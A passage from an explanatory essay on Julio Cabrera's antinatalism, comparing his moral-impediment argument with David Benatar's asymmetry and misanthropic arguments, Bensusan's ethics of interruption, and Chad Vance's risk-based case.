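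Bensusan develops an "ethics of interruption" as a rival to Cabrera's ethics of abstention. Its underlying concerns already appear in the first letter: how people depend on one another, how they sustain themselves to others' detriment, and how an appeal from someone else requires a decision. Such an ethics can be negative, in that it does not take the affirmation of life for granted, while focusing mainly on those already born.

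In his third letter, Cabrera grants that there are many kinds of negation, but asks in the title whether all of them are ethical. In the title of the fourth, he classes interruption as intra-worldly and abstention as structural. On that scheme, interruption happens within lives, so it does not settle whether to start one. But Bensusan seems to have the stronger case here, because if nobody can exist without coexisting, then living among others is as structural as ageing. Cabrera's own account of scarce room and time implies the same.

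They did not reach agreement. The introduction to the letters says the two ethics are so different that neither is genuinely negative by the other's standards, and describes this as an achievement of philosophy rather than a defeat. Bensusan (2019), in *Cabrera's book at Cambridge Scholars is out*, says the conversations also produced two versions of antinatalism.

### Starting a life and continuing one

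Cabrera denies that his argument against starting lives also condemns continuing them. Critics may say it must, since people who go on living go on harming others. In the *Critique* he treats starting and continuing as separate questions, and the epilogue says that even if life has a negative value, nothing makes ending it necessary. His logic is sound. A reason not to create a person is not a reason for anyone who exists to stop living, because a living person has attachments and plans, and other people love her and would suffer if they lost her. None of this is true of someone who was never conceived.

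## How does Cabrera's case differ from David Benatar's?

David Benatar also separates starting a life from continuing one. He thinks no life is worth starting, but many are worth continuing because the people living them have an interest in going on. His best-known reason for not starting a life concerns the value of pains and pleasures that never happen, not manipulation or the harm people do to one another.

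### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar, in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), starts from four claims:

1. Pain is bad when somebody has it.
2. Pleasure is good when somebody has it.
3. When there is no pain, that is good, even if nobody exists to enjoy it.
4. When there is no pleasure, that is not bad, unless somebody is missing out on it.

He then compares a situation in which some person, X, exists with one in which X never exists.

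| | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Benatar argues that never existing has an advantage over existing when it comes to pain, because having no pain is better than having some. In his view, existing has no matching advantage when it comes to pleasure, because nobody misses the pleasures of a life that never began. He concludes that coming into existence is always a harm on balance, even for a life of utter bliss that contains a single pinprick.

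### Two senses of "possible being"

The third claim is puzzling because it is hard to see how anything could be good for a person who never exists. Benatar answers that the absence of pain is good when judged by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed.

Cabrera (2011), in *Quality of Human Life and Non-existence*, objects that Benatar makes this move only for pain. Suppose a couple decide not to have a daughter, who would have suffered from migraines and loved swimming. They can imagine her and say that, for her sake, it is good that she has no migraines. But the girl they are imagining also loves to swim, so for her sake it is bad that she never will. Cabrera calls this the "counterfactual" conception of a possible being. Applied to both rows, it gives a symmetrical table:

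| Imagining X as existing | X exists | X never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: bad |

The couple could also refuse to imagine anybody. In that case there is no daughter, so nobody is free of migraines and nobody is missing the pool. This is the "empty" conception, and it gives a different symmetrical table:

| Imagining nobody | X exists | X never exists |
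|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: neither good nor bad |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: neither good nor bad |

According to Cabrera, Benatar reaches the results in his table by using the counterfactual conception of a "possible being" for pain and the empty conception for pleasure, so the term changes meaning between the third and fourth claims. Reversing the two conceptions would give an equally bad argument that existing always has the advantage.

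Benatar had considered both symmetrical tables in 2006. He rejects the one in which absent pleasures are bad as too strong, because people would then have to regret, for X's sake, that X never existed. He rejects the one in which absent pains are merely "not bad" as too weak, because he thinks avoiding the pains of existence is good. In a footnote, he grants that the symmetrical claim about pleasure is "logically possible" but calls it "actually false". Pointing out that one could describe absent pains and absent pleasures in the same way therefore does not refute him, but it does show that he needs a further reason for treating them differently.

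Benatar does not seem to have replied to Cabrera. Cabrera is not among the eight critics Benatar (2012) answers in *Still Better Never to Have Been*. The University of Cape Town's page on the book, which collects reviews and Benatar's responses, lists Cabrera's 2014 *Critique* but no response to it. According to the page, there are now too many reviews and articles for Benatar to answer them all.

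Benatar's reply to another critic, Thaddeus Metz, suggests how he might answer Cabrera. Metz had proposed that absent pain is merely "not bad" and absent pleasure merely "not good", which is close to Cabrera's table for the empty conception. In *Every Conceivable Harm* (2012), Benatar replies that by calling absent pain "good" he means that it is better than the pain X would have had, judged by the interests X has in the situation where X exists. This clarifies the third claim, but it also helps Cabrera, because having the pleasures is better than not having them when judged by those same interests. Benatar says it makes no sense to judge a never-existing person's lack of pleasure by the standards that apply to an existing person, but he uses an existing person's interests to judge the lack of pain.

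### What the asymmetry is supposed to explain

Benatar also defends the asymmetry by arguing that it best explains four other judgments, which he thinks most people accept. The most important is that people have a duty not to create someone who would be miserable, but no duty to create someone who would be happy. This is what one would expect if absent pain is good and absent pleasure is not bad.

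Cabrera denies that people accept the judgment. He argues that our societies treat having children as a moral duty, since families press for it, parents get social benefits, and people call those who abstain selfish. This evidence is mostly beside the point, because Benatar means duties based on the interests of the child. He made this clear when the philosopher David Spurrett raised a similar objection, citing religious and nationalist duties to reproduce. A grandmother who presses for grandchildren is not usually doing so for their sake. Cabrera comes closer to answering Benatar when he says that people who think life is very valuable also think it right to give it, but few of them would say that a couple with two children wrongs a third by not having it.

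Cabrera's objection to Benatar's second judgment is stronger. Benatar holds that it is strange to have a child for the child's own benefit but not strange to avoid having one because it would suffer. Cabrera replies that parents often say they are benefiting their children by having them, and that avoiding a child for its own sake sounds normal only if the child would be very ill. Most people would find it odd if a couple gave the ordinary hardships of life as their reason. This is a good point because Benatar's asymmetry applies to ordinary pains as much as to terrible ones. Benatar told Spurrett that people who talk of having a child for its own sake have not thought the matter through, and compared them to people who address the dead in death notices. He may be right, but this reply weakens his argument, which appeals to what people generally accept.

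The last two judgments concern regret. Benatar thinks nobody can regret, for a child's sake, never having had that child, even if the child would have been happy. He also thinks nobody needs to mourn the missing inhabitants of an empty island. Cabrera imagines someone who wanted to build an amusement park on such an island and feels sorry for all the people who will never enjoy it. But those people presumably live elsewhere and are missing out on the park, and Benatar agrees that the absence of pleasure is bad when existing people are deprived of it.

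Cabrera could have accepted the judgment about duties and explained it differently. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism*, the philosopher David DeGrazia explains it by saying that duties not to harm are much stronger than duties to benefit, and that reproductive freedom also counts. This would explain why nobody has to create happy people without implying that absent pleasures don't matter. It would also suit Cabrera, whose argument relies on the wrongness of harming and manipulating.

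Other philosophers have objected to Benatar's argument from asymmetry in different ways. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts the asymmetry but denies that it makes never existing better. Häyry and Sukenick (2024), in *Antinatalism, Extinction, and the End of Procreative Self-Corruption*, defend antinatalism but call the argument "incomprehensible".

### Counting pains

Benatar's other main argument is that human lives are much worse than people believe. Even healthy people spend much of their time hungry, tired, too hot, too cold or frustrated, and most will eventually face serious illness, their own or that of someone they love. He argues that people are content because they tend to remember good things better than bad ones, adapt to misfortune, and compare themselves with others. He thinks the quality of a life depends on how its pleasures and pains are distributed as well as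 on how much of each it contains, and that some experiences are too bad for anything to make up for them.

Cabrera thinks this argument is basically correct, but because it relies on a record of how people have suffered so far, optimists can reply that medicine and technology will improve life. They already talk about stopping ageing, replacing failed organs and rewriting the genome to increase well-being. They can argue that people should go on having children in a bad world because later generations may live in a much better one. Cabrera would rather rely on decay and death, which he says are structural features of every life, than on ailments such as allergies and headaches, which some people never have.

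Cabrera's structural argument is less secure against technology than he suggests. If medicine stopped ageing, a human life would no longer decay from birth. Cabrera replies that such treatments would block the birth of new generations and cause social and political conflict. But these are predictions about the world, as the optimists' are. People who didn't age would still die eventually, if only in accidents, but Cabrera objects to the slow wearing away rather than to death itself. Such a change would weaken his claim about moral impediment less than his claim about terminality, because people who never aged would still compete for jobs and admiration.

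In 2019, Cabrera still called Benatar's approach "merely empiricist and utilitarian", which is at best half right. Ordinary utilitarians would count a new person's potential happiness as a reason to create her, but Benatar denies in his asymmetry argument that the absence of that happiness is bad. Benatar also makes at least one structural point, which Cabrera noticed in 2011. Benatar writes that coming into existence is bad partly because it "invariably leads to the harm of ceasing to exist".

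### Does the asymmetry need the evidence about life?

Benatar presents his two arguments as independent, so that a reader who rejects the asymmetry can still be persuaded that life is bad. Cabrera agrees that the argument from evidence about life can stand alone but argues that the asymmetry cannot. An existing person who has no pain is better off, whereas someone who avoids pain by never existing also misses everything else in life. Whether avoiding the pain is worth missing the rest depends on how good life is.

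Cabrera raises the same objection to Benatar's analogy of two people, Sick and Healthy. Sick often falls ill but recovers quickly, while Healthy never falls ill but lacks the ability to recover quickly. That ability is good for Sick, but it doesn't make him better off than Healthy, who doesn't need it. Benatar compares pleasure to quick recovery because he thinks pleasure is valuable only to those who exist. Cabrera objects that Healthy is alive and enjoying his health, and that if the only way never to fall ill were never to exist, falling ill from time to time might be better.

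Cabrera concludes that Benatar could have put the evidence about the quality of life first, or left out the asymmetry altogether. He is right if the question is whether procreation is wrong. A single pinprick in a blissful life is hardly a reason not to have a child, so anyone arguing from the asymmetry still has to show that the harm is large. By 2015 Benatar himself held that the degree of harm matters to the morality of procreation. But Cabrera goes too far if he means that the asymmetry can be true only if life is bad. The judgments Benatar uses to support it, such as that we have no duty to create happy people, would be just as plausible if most people flourished.

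### People as a danger to others

None of this involves harm that the child will do. Benatar's closest argument to moral impediment came later, in *The Misanthropic Argument for Anti-natalism* (2015). He argues there that people have a presumptive duty not to create new members of a species that causes vast amounts of harm, and that humans are such a species. Good enough reasons can override a presumptive duty.

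Benatar's evidence is mostly quantitative. He lists genocides, wars and environmental damage, and says that people slaughter more than 63 billion land animals and kill about 100 billion aquatic animals every year. He estimates that an average meat eater eats at least 1,690 animals in a lifetime. He also mentions lying, cheating and breaking confidences, which are closest to Cabrera's everyday examples.

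The two arguments differ about who is wronged. In Benatar's misanthropic argument, the victims are the people and animals that the new person will hurt. In Cabrera's, the main victim is the new person herself, because her parents have put her in a situation where she cannot avoid harming or manipulating others. Cabrera's minimal ethical demand covers only human beings, so he leaves out most of Benatar's evidence. He also blames people's situation rather than the people themselves, whereas Benatar writes about the dark side of human nature.

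They also disagree about whether the amount of harm matters. Suppose a couple could know that their daughter would be a vegan surgeon who saved hundreds of lives. Benatar grants that a person's good deeds could in principle outweigh the harm she does, though he thinks this very rarely happens and that saving two lives would not make up for one murder. For Cabrera, the daughter's good deeds would not remove the impediment, because she would still have disappointed the other candidates for her post and wounded somebody's pride.

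Cabrera's claim is therefore harder to reject, but it gives a weaker reason not to have children. Benatar asks readers to imagine people breeding an animal as destructive as humans, and he is surely right that there would be an outcry. But nobody would object to breeding an animal merely because it would hurt another animal at some point in its life.

Chad Vance, in the forthcoming *A Risk-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, combines concern for the child with concern for the people the child may harm. Vance accepts that most lives are worth living but estimates that a child born in the United States has at least a 25% chance of suffering something horrific, such as disabling pain, rape or an early death. Vance also estimates a 15–20% chance that the child will commit murder, rape, or serious violence against a partner or child. Vance argues that parents wrong their child by imposing the first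 risk, and become complicit in harming other people by taking the second.

The second estimate is shaky, because Vance found no figures for how many people commit partner or child abuse and assumed that there are half as many abusers as victims. Parents may also reply that their own child's risk is below average. That reply would not work against Cabrera, who makes no exceptions, but the harms Vance has in mind are far more serious than a rival's disappointment. Vance also thinks procreation could become permissible if people reduced disease and violence enough. Cabrera's structural argument rules this out.

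### Who came first, and in which language

Cabrera published his antinatalism well before Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been*. The aphorisms of the *Projeto* were out by 1990, and the Spanish *Crítica* followed in 1996, a year before the article in which Benatar first set out the asymmetry. Other twentieth-century writers, such as the Norwegian Peter Zapffe, had questioned procreation before either of them. Cabrera's priority does not suggest that Benatar borrowed from him, because their arguments are so different.

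In a note added to the English *Critique*, Cabrera says the "stigma of not writing in English" can make philosophical work disappear, and gives this as the main reason for the translation. In 2019 he wrote more bluntly that what is not written in English "does not exist in the philosophical panorama". He added that Benatar's book had at least shown that Cabrera's own ideas were not absurd, or that important publishers could fall for absurd ideas too.

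The complaint is partly justified. His 2011 article, written in English, has found some readers. *Antinatalist Procreationism and Humanity's Cosmic Significance* (Lo Sapio 2024) cites it for the objection that the asymmetry does not show how much people suffer. But Cabrera also says that his colleagues in Argentina and Brazil, who could read him without a translation, gave him little support over the decades.
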